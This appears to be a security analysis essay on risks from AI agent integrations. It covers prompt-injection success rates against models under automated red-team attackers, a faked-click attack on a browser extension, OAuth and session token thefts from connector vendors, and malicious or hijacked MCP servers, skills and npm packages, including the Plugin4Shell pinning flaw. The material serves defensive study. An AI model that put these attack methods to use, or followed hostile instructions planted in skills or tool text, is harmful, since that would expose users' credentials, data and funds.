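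When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like it might involve hacking, a safety filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Without the probes, Opus 4.8 gave the answer in every one of Shade's successful attacks. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. The newer model may therefore be very resistant. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filter determined which model answered each request, and the attacks most likely to succeed may also have been the most likely to trigger it.

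### Whether better training will remove the problem

People who expect training to solve prompt injection can cite rapid progress. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a similar test of 14 scenarios in September, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's browser test, with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against that model in any of the 110 scenarios.

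Attackers have improved as well. In a coding test in February, none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded. By September, a stronger attacker was regularly defeating Opus 4.8, a later model, on coding tasks. The February result was accurate for the attacker Anthropic used at the time, but it didn't carry over to the next one. OpenAI has a similar problem with older tests. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models have already "saturated" the common ones, meaning that they score too well for the tests to be informative. OpenAI has trained its own automated attacker to find new weaknesses before release.

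Shade has advantages that a real attacker lacks. It trains on the exact tasks it will face, and nobody notices its failures. An attacker usually doesn't know what else the victim has connected, and 200 strange emails would attract attention. Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive" for this reason. The 56.87% figure is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

But real attackers can try many victims at once, which Shade's score doesn't measure. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. On the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If that rate applied to each inbox, the thousand emails would compromise about one agent on average, and sending them costs almost nothing. The risk is small for an individual user but greater for a company with thousands of agents that read outside text every day.

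Some requests also go to models other than the best one. Fable 5.1's weakness in the coding test came from an older model behind the same product. Many agents run on cheaper models, and the gap between 1.0% and 53% on the same benchmark is large enough that a developer's choice of model may matter more than any single integration. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

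So training has made premise 3 much less true of some agents than of others. Outsiders can still feed text through an integration as easily as before, since anyone can send an email or file an issue, but it is harder to get a well-trained model to act on that text. The designs that limit what the model can do after reading such text are a separate defence that doesn't rely on its judgement.

Some attacks also avoid the model's judgement by imitating the user. In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but didn't check that the click was real. A minor extension, perhaps one that changes a page's colours, could therefore fake the click. The model then received an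 ordinary request, with no suspicious text, through the channel reserved for its user.

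## Connectors that store access tokens for other systems

An attacker who has stolen an access token can bypass the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't stop them. One company may hold such tokens for hundreds of customers, and whoever breaks into it can enter those customers' accounts, even if the customers' own systems have no flaw. Since August 2025, attackers have stolen tokens from the makers of a website chat widget and an AI office product, and from a web host's MCP server.

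### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites so that visitors can contact them. Salesloft, the company behind it, let customers connect Drift to Salesforce, a service where businesses keep records of their customers, sales and support requests. Drift used OAuth tokens to access each customer's Salesforce account.

In August 2025 an attacker who had broken into Salesloft used a connector's stored access tokens to copy data from hundreds of organisations. The thefts ran from August 8 to at least August 18, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud platform. Larsen and colleagues believe that collecting these credentials was the campaign's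 main purpose.

The attacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's platform. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

Salesloft at first indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts (Google's office accounts for businesses). Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. Each email token gave access only to the account that someone had connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use it to read a colleague's mail.

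### The theft from Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, was one of the victims. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and Salesforce to manage customer support. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of what the attacker did.

The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12, using the Salesloft integration's stolen credential. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare stored and handled support cases, and checked how many requests they could make without hitting Salesforce's limits. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, they returned on August 16 to count the cases. On August 17 they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare later reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

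Salesloft cancelled the tokens three days after the export of Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare didn't learn of the problem until August 23, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It then removed all Salesloft software from its systems, disconnected every other outside integration from Salesforce, and reconnected them one by one with new credentials. It notified the affected customers on September 2.

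The stolen text included customers' contact details and their correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some paste in a key or a log while trying to get a problem fixed. Cloudflare wrote software to search the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program act on a customer's Cloudflare account. A chat widget on Cloudflare's website had therefore exposed tokens for the accounts of customers who may never have used the chat. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

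The attacker didn't get into Cloudflare's own services or infrastructure. The separation between those systems and Salesforce probably did more to limit the damage than the scope of Drift's token. Cloudflare doesn't list the token's permissions, but they evidently covered more than support cases, because the attacker also counted Cloudflare's accounts, contacts and users. A chat widget may need to look up a contact or record a new enquiry, but it's hard to see why it would need to export every support case.

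The Drift theft therefore supports the premises that a peripheral integration can have access far beyond its purpose and that outsiders can gain control of that access. It provides no evidence about whether models can resist manipulation, because the theft would have worked the same way if Drift had been a plain contact form with the same Salesforce token.

### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had read some of its customers' stored credentials. Vercel (2026) traced the incident to "a small, third-party AI tool" called Context.ai, which one of its employees used. Vercel warned that the compromise could affect the tool's hundreds of users across many organisations.

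According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), the attack began in about February, when Lumma Stealer, malware that copies saved credentials, infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. In about March the attacker got into Context.ai's cloud systems and copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of its consumer product, the Context AI Office Suite. One of those tokens gave access to a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.

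Shutting out an intruder doesn't revoke the tokens they have already copied. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion in March, but didn't learn about the stolen tokens until Vercel investigated.

The attacker moved from the employee's Google account to their Vercel account, and from there into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel hasn't explained how the attacker got from the Google account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests that the two accounts may have shared a sign-in, or that the attacker may have found credentials in the employee's email or documents, but it has no evidence for either.

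Inside Vercel, the attacker read customers' *environment variables*, settings a host passes to an application when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys for payment or AI services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from viewing its value afterwards. The attacker could read variables without this mark, while those with it appear to have remained protected. The setting was off by default, so a database password lacked this protection unless the customer turned it on.

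Trend Micro lists the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but Vercel reported in its bulletin that the attacker decrypted them. Vercel's account is probably more accurate, since it runs the system. The distinction made little practical difference to customers, because the intruder had access to a system that could decrypt the values.

Vercel hasn't published the number of customers affected. It first described them as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of more affected accounts. It also worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes, and found no tampering. A malicious change to those packages could have affected many developers who had never stored anything with Vercel.

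One customer said that OpenAI had warned them on April 10 about a leaked key, and that the key had only ever existed at Vercel. Vercel disclosed the incident nine days later. If this single report is accurate, at least one stolen key was circulating before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs. The report doesn't show that Vercel knew about the breach on April 10. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 2026, after completing its repairs.

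Vercel's customers had no relationship with Context.ai. A customer could have checked all its own integrations and still lost a database password because one Vercel employee had connected Context.ai to a Google account.

### Mittwald

Mittwald, a German web host that mainly serves web agencies, offered an MCP server so that customers could manage their websites through an AI assistant instead of its control panel, mStudio. The server handled *session tokens*, which a service issues after someone logs in so that they don't have to log in again for every action.

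*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises in English a timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7, 2026. An attacker first tested a flaw in Mittwald's MCP server on October 21. Over the following days they registered test accounts and moved around the platform as a regular customer. On October 27 they opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on November 4, identified the MCP server as the way in, and switched it off.

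The attacker had copied the session tokens of customers who used the server. Each token gave access to mStudio with its owner's rights, including every project the owner could manage, which for a web agency could mean the websites of many clients. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, couldn't prevent this. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, a post by another web host, explains that a token represents a login that has already taken place, so whoever holds it doesn't have to enter a password or a code.

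Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. Cyberdine Systems reported signs that someone had opened files, databases or mailboxes in some of them. Mittwald cancelled all the session tokens, blocked other access keys as a precaution, and temporarily closed its control panel. It reported no sign that anyone had published customers' data.

The attackers returned during the night before November 12, this time through a flaw in Mittwald's company website. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, writes that Mittwald shut down the control panel again while it investigated, and found no intrusion into its internal systems. It restored the panel by around midday on November 13.

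Mittwald, however, left the MCP server off indefinitely and directed customers to its command-line tool. This is unusually direct evidence that the server was peripheral, because customers could still run their websites without it. Yet a token stolen from the server let an attacker do anything the token's owner could do in the control panel.

By November 13, Mittwald had not described the flaw used in the attack or published the detailed report it had announced for the week of November 9. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in the libraries, other companies that use them could also be vulnerable.

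It is also unclear whether the attacker used AI. Meyer believes so, because the logs sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer, but ordinary scripts can also work that fast. Mittwald gave no other evidence and didn't immediately respond when The Record asked how it had distinguished AI tools from scripts.

### How the thefts compare

| | Salesloft Drift | Vercel | Mittwald |
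|---|---|---|---|
| First point of entry | Salesloft's systems | Malware on a Context.ai employee's computer | A flaw in Mittwald's MCP server |
| Credential held | OAuth tokens for customers' Salesforce and some Google accounts | An OAuth token for a Vercel employee's Google account | Session tokens for customers' mStudio accounts |
| Systems reached | Salesforce records at hundreds of organisations, and a few email accounts | The employee's Google and Vercel accounts, then Vercel's internal systems and some customers' environment variables | 56 customer projects |
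| What limited the damage | Each email token opened one account; at Cloudflare, Salesforce was separate from the company's own infrastructure | Variables marked "sensitive" appear to have stayed unreadable | Only customers who had used the MCP server had tokens to steal; Mittwald then cancelled the tokens |

In each incident, the stolen token gave access to places that held more credentials. Cloudflare's support cases contained API tokens, Vercel's environment variables contained customers' keys, and Mittwald advised affected customers to replace the passwords for any database, email account or outside service stored in their projects. An integration's reach therefore includes whatever an attacker can open with the credentials they find through it. The integration's list of permissions doesn't show this, so an owner may approve "read support cases" as harmless without knowing that a customer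 once pasted a key into one.

Stolen tokens also make an intruder hard to notice. A service expects an integration to log in regularly, so a thief with the integration's token can look like normal traffic. Cloudflare began to respond 11 days after the attacker's first login, and only because two other companies alerted it. Mittwald took eight days to notice its intruder. At Vercel, Trend Micro puts the time between the malware infection and the public disclosure at about two months. (It originally reported 22 months, then corrected the figure when Context.ai published its own account.)

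Changing a password may not help either, because OAuth tokens can survive the change, according to Trend Micro. It adds that few organisations review these tokens after first approving them. An employee who changed their Google password after hearing rumours of a breach at Context.ai might have felt safe while the old token still worked.

The three cases show that a break-in at one supplier can expose many organisations at once. The person who broke into Salesloft collected working tokens for hundreds of companies, while an attacker who relies on prompt injection has to succeed separately against each agent. The cases don't show how often connectors leak tokens. They are public because something went wrong, and many other companies hold similar tokens without any reported theft.

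### Whether stolen tokens are an AI problem

People who see these as ordinary access failures can point out that no model made a mistake. The chat agent at Cloudflare didn't misread anything, Context.ai's model didn't obey a hidden instruction, and Mittwald's attacker targeted the server and didn't need to deceive a customer's assistant. The thefts would still have worked if the AI in all three products had been replaced with conventional software that held the same tokens.

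Writing about Mittwald, David says "The lesson is older than AI" and recommends treating an MCP server like any other programming interface. Trend Micro calls OAuth compromises a known and studied risk, and wants companies to review each connected app as they would a supplier. Cloudflare's advice after the Drift theft included replacing credentials frequently and monitoring large exports more closely. That advice would make equal sense for a company with no AI products.

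Other German web hosts had security incidents in the same weeks, none of them reported to involve an AI connector. Cyberdine Systems' *DomainFactory-Angriff* describes an attacker who got into DomainFactory's reseller portal in late October and obtained log files where the company had mistakenly recorded passwords. In mid-November, unauthorised people could reach some internal systems of another host, Contabo. The second attack on Mittwald itself came through its website. A company that responded by concentrating on its AI tools could easily neglect the portal or the logs.

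The strongest argument for calling token theft an AI problem is that AI products give people a reason to create so many tokens, since an agent can do more with each account it can access. Mittwald built its MCP server specifically for AI assistants. Without them, there would have been no such server to attack and no customer session tokens on it to steal.

AI assistants also create pressure for broad permissions. The developer of a photo-printing service knows in advance that it only needs to view photos. An office assistant may have to find a contract one day and email a client the next, so a user who can't predict their requests has a reason to approve everything. Cyberdine Systems adds that people often connect assistants with an administrator's rights because this raises the fewest questions during setup. Giving each connector a narrower token is an old remedy, but it is harder to apply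 to assistants because people buy them for their flexibility.

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had accelerated the attack on his company, mainly because the intruders moved quickly and understood Vercel's systems well. That is weak evidence, for the same reason as at Mittwald. Even if both suspicions are correct, the attackers' use of AI doesn't make the theft of credentials an AI problem.

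Attackers used one of Binance's own AI tools in stealing about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20 they used the tool, together with an engineer's compromised computer, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that every other step was conventional. Neither report establishes what the tool was connected to, whether it held any tokens, or whether anyone manipulated its model, so the theft can't count as a case of a peripheral integration or as evidence for either side of this dispute.

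The ordinary-access reading correctly describes how the thefts worked and most of the repairs they call for. The AI reading concerns why the tokens were there to steal. It is strongest for Mittwald, where the exposed server existed only to serve AI assistants. It is weaker for Vercel, because an employee could just as well have connected a conventional office tool to the same Google account, and the attack began with malware on a computer at another company. It is weakest for Drift, because businesses would want website chats added to their sales records with or without a language model.

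The dispute matters less to the claim about peripheral integrations than it may seem, because the claim covers valuable systems attached to the same organisation as well as those attached to the same agent. A chat widget can endanger an organisation even if its model does not fail.

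## Malicious and hijacked plugins

An attacker who publishes a plugin, or takes over someone else's, can wait for users to install hostile code on their own computers, whereas stealing tokens from a connector's maker requires breaking into that company. Either attack may work without manipulating a model.

### What installed code can do before the first tool call

When a user adds a local MCP server to an application such as Claude Desktop or Cursor, the application starts it as an ordinary program. The program has to be running before it can list its tools, and its author can also make it do other things as soon as it starts. By the time the agent asks for permission to call a tool, the program may already have copied the user's saved passwords.

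Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns that nothing in a Claude Code plugin runs in a sandbox and that every part has all the user's permissions. The parts can also start one another. A skill may invoke a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, and the user approves only the original installation. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* adds that a plugin on an employee's machine can usually reach any internal company system the employee can.

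A skill that contains only text can do similar damage if the agent can run commands. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's own authority. The attack works only if the model follows the instructions, but people install skills for the model to follow.

One plugin can now also work in many agents. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard that packages skills and MCP servers together for any compatible agent. GitHub published it on August 6, 2026 with Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and others. The standard saves developers, and could save attackers, from building the same plugin several times.

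Malicious code gets into plugins in four main ways. An attacker can imitate a known product, a developer can add malicious code to their own legitimate package, someone can take over a maintainer's account, or an update mechanism can install something other than the version a reviewer approved. Some attackers combine these methods.

### Fake servers on GitHub

On November 26, 2026, the security company Apiiro reported that two MCP servers on GitHub were malware. Traders on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster earn points towards token giveaways, and the attackers had presented the servers as tools for checking a trader's points and eligibility. These were low-importance integrations, because a trader could do without them indefinitely.

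According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a user had to find one of the fake MCP servers, copy it from GitHub and connect it to an agent. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, the malware started before the agent's first tool call. The attackers didn't use prompt injection or exploit a flaw in the agent.

One part of the malware stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and other applications. Another part monitored the clipboard and, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, replaced it with one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers. A user who pasted the address without checking it would send the money to the attackers.

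Apiiro found that those addresses had received about $49,900 since February, but it didn't publish the number of victims. It's unclear how much of the money came through the MCP servers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports 36 live repositories in the whole operation. Two were MCP servers and the other 34 offered things like trading bots and wallet tools, so the MCP servers may have brought in very little.

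The attackers had also faked the projects' popularity, which a careful user might have checked. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked like part of a batch created for the purpose. One of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run.

GitHub had removed 17 of the repositories by the day of Apiiro's report, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later. The attackers didn't use npm or PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages, so scanning those registries could not detect the attack.

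Attackers had imitated a minor tool before. In February 2026, The Hacker News reported on an altered copy of an MCP server for Oura, which makes health trackers. The copy installed a different data-stealing program.

### An honest package that turned hostile

Postmark, an email delivery service, maintains an official GitHub project that lets AI agents send email through it. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that an npm package with the same name, postmark-mcp, was secretly copying outgoing email to its author. He had taken the official project's code and published it himself. The first 15 versions were harmless, and developers recommended the package to their colleagues.

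In version 1.0.16, the author added one line of code that copied every email an agent sent through the package to an address he controlled. The agent had no sign of this, because every message still reached its intended recipient.

A background check on the author probably wouldn't have helped. Koi found that he used his real name and had published legitimate projects before. He didn't reply when Koi asked for an explanation, so his motive is unknown.

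Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week is the only measurement of the package's use. Koi guessed that a fifth of those downloads were in active use, counted each of these as an organisation, and assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate", but ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes the number of emails without the assumptions behind it. Neither Koi nor ITPro names a confirmed victim.

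The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him. That prevented new installations, but copies already on people's machines kept copying email. Koi advised users to uninstall the package and replace any credentials they had sent by email while using it.

The case is good evidence for premise 3, that outsiders can in practice gain control of an integration. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, that the integration's reach goes far beyond its purpose. The package could probably have read other files on the user's machine, but Koi reports only that it copied the messages it was sending, and any tool that sends email needs access to those. A sandbox might not have stopped the copying, since Postmark would have delivered the extra copies along with the originals.

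### Cloned skills that became popular first

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a similar change from harmless to hostile on a larger scale. On July 2, 2026, an attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, to a GitHub account with a similar name. By July 5, people were installing the copied skills through skills.sh, Vercel's public skill registry. The copies were still identical to the originals.

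On July 11 the attacker changed the skills. An agent that followed their new setup instructions would download and run a program that collected credentials. The skills were already on the registry's trending list that day, and six of them had a combined 46,600 installs.

The program searched more than 100 locations for keys to servers and cloud accounts, database passwords, and tokens for publishing software. A developer's machine often holds all of these, and none is related to Paperclip. When researchers at Zenity Labs ran the skills in a controlled environment, the program collected credentials as designed.

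By August 2 the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that this isn't a count of people, and it doesn't know how many victims there were. Someone who installed several of the skills is counted several times, and the total includes installs made before July 11, while the skills were still harmless. An installed skill also didn't mean the agent had run the program, because the hostile instructions concerned the setup of Paperclip itself. Zenity Labs therefore advises users to treat a machine as compromised if the program ran on it, and otherwise to investigate.

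Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. As with postmark-mcp, installed copies remained. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to delete those themselves.

The same attacker also published two hostile packages on PyPI that July. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the altered skills stayed available for 22 days. Attackers have published hostile packages on PyPI for years, and outside companies constantly scan it for suspicious code. Skills are mostly plain-language instructions, which may be harder to scan.

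### Taking over a maintainer's account

An attacker who takes over an established project doesn't need to build a reputation. On June 17, 2026, an attacker took control of the npm account of a maintainer of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The account could publish packages across the whole project. Makari reports in *Over 140 popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker republished 141 packages in 45 minutes.

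Each new version depended on an additional package that imitated a popular library for handling dates. The package's first release was harmless, but a later one downloaded and ran malware as soon as someone installed it, even if no agent ever started or called a tool. According to OX Security (2026), the malware included a program for stealing cryptocurrency.

Microsoft (2026) reported its findings to npm's security team. The hostile packages have since been removed, and the attacker has lost the right to publish under Mastra's name. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to a group it calls Sapphire Sleet, which it also blames for an April attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. Likhith (2026), in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, advised anyone who had installed a Mastra package that day to assume their environment was compromised.

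An agent built on Mastra can't run without it, so its owner would notice at once if it failed. The attack is therefore evidence against the idea that attackers mainly look for minor add-ons. A company that checked its plugins thoroughly could still have installed the malware with its framework. The false date library was a minor component, but the attacker could add it only because they already controlled the maintainer's account.

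In September 2026, attackers used the same route to publish hostile versions of a MemTensor plugin that gives OpenClaw agents a memory. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) relays reports that the attackers obtained the publishing tokens through MemTensor's automated release process. The malware ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, and it stole cloud keys and access tokens. OpenClaw works without this plugin, so the case fits the claim about peripheral integrations better than the Mastra case does.

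### Plugin4Shell and the failure of version pins

Several of these attacks relied on a change made after people had begun to trust a package. The usual defence is *version pinning*. Git, the program most developers use to track their code, gives each saved version a *commit hash*, a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents, so changing the code produces a different hash. A reviewer can approve one version of a plugin and have the marketplace record its hash. Agents should then install exactly that version, even if the author later publishes another.

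On September 17, 2026, Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman of AIR Security disclosed a flaw they named Plugin4Shell in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that the code it received was that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in order. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (2026) describes the fix as one line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

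To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways to get it: the plugin's author turns hostile, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. The flaw removed the protection that was supposed to remain after a takeover, but didn't give attackers a new way to take over plugins.

AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything, though Sakis (2026) specifies in *Plugin4Shell* that this applies when automatic updates are on. AIR Security's phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to agents with the flaw, not to break-ins. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its own plugin marketplace. However, two vendors changed their software in response, which supports the central finding.

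AIR Security found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared its account with the vendors' own pages on September 27, with these results:

| Agent | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR Security on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR Security verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix |
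| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the product and moved consumer users to another one in June |

Users of the two repaired agents could easily have missed the reason to update. Anthropic didn't mention the fix in its release notes. Digital Matters found no public advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking a security flaw. A company that updates promptly only for announced security fixes might have kept a vulnerable version for months.

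### Downloads and confirmed victims

Most figures that security companies publish about these attacks are download counts, which can differ greatly from the number of people harmed. A build system may download the same package every time it assembles a company's software, and a person may download a package and never run it. A weekly figure may also reflect the package's normal downloads, most of them from before the attack.

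Estimates for Mastra show how imprecise such figures can be. On the same day, Likhith put the combined downloads of the affected packages at more than 1.1 million a week, while OX Security estimated about 8 million, roughly seven times as many. According to Makari, the core package alone accounted for 918,000. These figures indicate how widely developers use Mastra, but not how many people installed a hostile version before it was removed.

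In an earlier experiment, AIR Security's researchers released their own malicious skill and, by the company's account, gained control of more than 26,000 agents. This is stronger evidence than an install counter because the figure covers agents the researchers could control. The experiment shows how far a hostile skill can spread if people like it, but not how often real attackers manage this.

An attack with few direct victims can also harm many other people. The cloned skills searched for tokens used to publish software, and an attacker with one of these tokens can put malware into a package that thousands of people use. The Mastra attack began with one maintainer's account.

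### What pinning, signing and review can stop

Pinning a version protects users from later changes, as long as the agent enforces the pin. A developer who had pinned postmark-mcp to one of its first 15 versions would have kept a working tool that copied nothing. Someone who had pinned Mastra and all its dependencies would not have received the attacker's packages. Red Hat explains that without a pin, a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment.

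Pinning a plugin doesn't protect someone whose first installation is already malicious, as with the fake crypto helpers. It also covers only the plugin's own files. If a skill's instructions have the agent download a program from another site, whoever controls that site can change the program without changing the pinned skill.

Pinning also has a drawback, because a pinned version doesn't receive security fixes. Backslash Security reviewed the Codex releases from April 30 to June 18, 2026, and found a series of fixes to the rules on what the agent may do without approval and what it may contact over the network. A company that had pinned an earlier release would have missed all of them. Plugin4Shell is another example. If a company pins Claude Code itself to a version older than 2.1.179, its plugin pins remain unreliable.

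*Signing* is a way to check who published a package. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a signature for each release, and the user's software checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved that exact release, but not that the release is harmless.

Signing could therefore have helped against only some of these attacks. Users who insisted on Postmark's own signature would have rejected postmark-mcp from the start. Requiring a signature from the package's actual author would not have helped, because he wrote the hostile version himself and could have signed it. In Mastra's case, a signing key stored separately from the npm account might have stopped the attacker, as long as users' software refused unsigned releases. But many projects sign releases automatically, and an attacker who controls the release process, as MemTensor's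 attackers reportedly did, may get valid signatures too.

*Marketplace review* means examining a plugin before listing it. A reviewer who looked at the cloned skills between July 5 and July 10 would have found exact copies of legitimate ones, under a false name. The attacker added hostile code elsewhere in the same repository on July 6, but a review limited to the skills would have missed it. To catch the later change, the marketplace would have had to review each new version before passing it on, or pin the approved version and list new ones only after another review. Some marketplaces don't review plugins at all. The security company OX found no vetting across 15,465 listed servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

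Even a marketplace that reviewed every version couldn't have fully protected its users from Plugin4Shell, because the marketplace supplies the pin but the agent on the user's machine controls what is installed. AIR Security concludes that only a fix to the agent restores the protection.

An organisation can also review additions itself. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, introduced by GitHub in November 2026, that lets administrators require Copilot's skills, MCP servers and other additions to arrive through plugins. This would stop an employee from connecting a crypto helper they had found in a search. It also makes the plugin installer more important, so a company using the setting has more reason to find out whether GitHub has fixed Plugin4Shell in Copilot.

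Someone still has to read each new version before approving it. A company may accept that work for the framework its agents run on, but the work is harder to justify for a tool that checks reward points. An employee who wants such a tool may find it quicker to install one without asking.

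## How carefully integrations are checked before use

Premise 1 is that organisations and users check peripheral integrations less carefully than the systems beside them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which researchers gather thousands of public MCP servers and count problems that a careful check might have caught.

These surveys count different things. A *risky capability* is something a tool can do that an attacker could misuse, such as reading files. A *software flaw* is a mistake that lets an attacker make the tool do something its developer didn't intend. *Malice* means the developer set out to harm the user. A tool that fetches web pages has a risky capability even if its code has no flaws, because its job requires bringing in text from strangers.

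### Risky capabilities

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public listings. They looked for tools that could take in outside text, read private data or send data out, which are roughly the three parts of the lethal trifecta. A language model and human reviewers picked out 5,666 candidates from the tools' descriptions. The researchers then had an agent try the candidates and confirmed that 1,062 could do what their descriptions suggested. Of the 1,360 servers, 370 (27.2%) had at least one such tool.

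The paper calls these tools "exploitable", but the 27.2% figure is based on their capabilities, not on flaws in them. Only two servers had all three capabilities. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed an account that the researchers couldn't easily open, such as one requiring a company login. One author works for Chaitin, a security company.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers for sensitive operations and found network operations in 1,438 and system operations, such as starting another program, in 1,237. Many of these servers probably need these operations, since even a weather lookup has to contact a forecasting service.

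*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that checks MCP servers for capabilities such as running commands or writing files. The scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples from a collection of tool-poisoning attacks. It also flagged all nine servers in a deliberately vulnerable set when it ran them, but missed the seven written in JavaScript when it only read their code. The paper doesn't survey public servers, and it reports no tests on harmless servers, so its results don't show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

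### Software flaws

In November 2026, Zha and colleagues published an automated analysis of the code of 10,121 servers they had collected between April and July 2025. Their program produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They tried to reproduce the 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124. Most of the other reports may therefore describe real flaws, but several reports can describe the same one. Zha and colleagues treat the total as a sign of risk, not as a measure of how common flaws are.

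About 31% of the reports involved several tools on one server, where one tool makes it possible to misuse another. A reviewer who examined each tool separately could easily miss these combinations.

*Stars Don’t Save You* covers 9,695 servers and comes from TrendAI, which sells products that protect AI agents. An automated audit found problems in 5,832 of the servers, but for 3,573 of those the only problem was that the server didn't require callers to log in. TrendAI set those aside and describes the problems in the remaining 2,259, or 23% of all the servers, as confirmed, although people had checked only a random selection by hand.

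The problems came from an earlier sweep of about 19,000 servers. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* shows how much the number of flaws reported by such a sweep can shrink when the findings are checked. An AI agent first flagged 17,558 flaws. A second agent removed the obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent that used a different model, and it accepted only 438.

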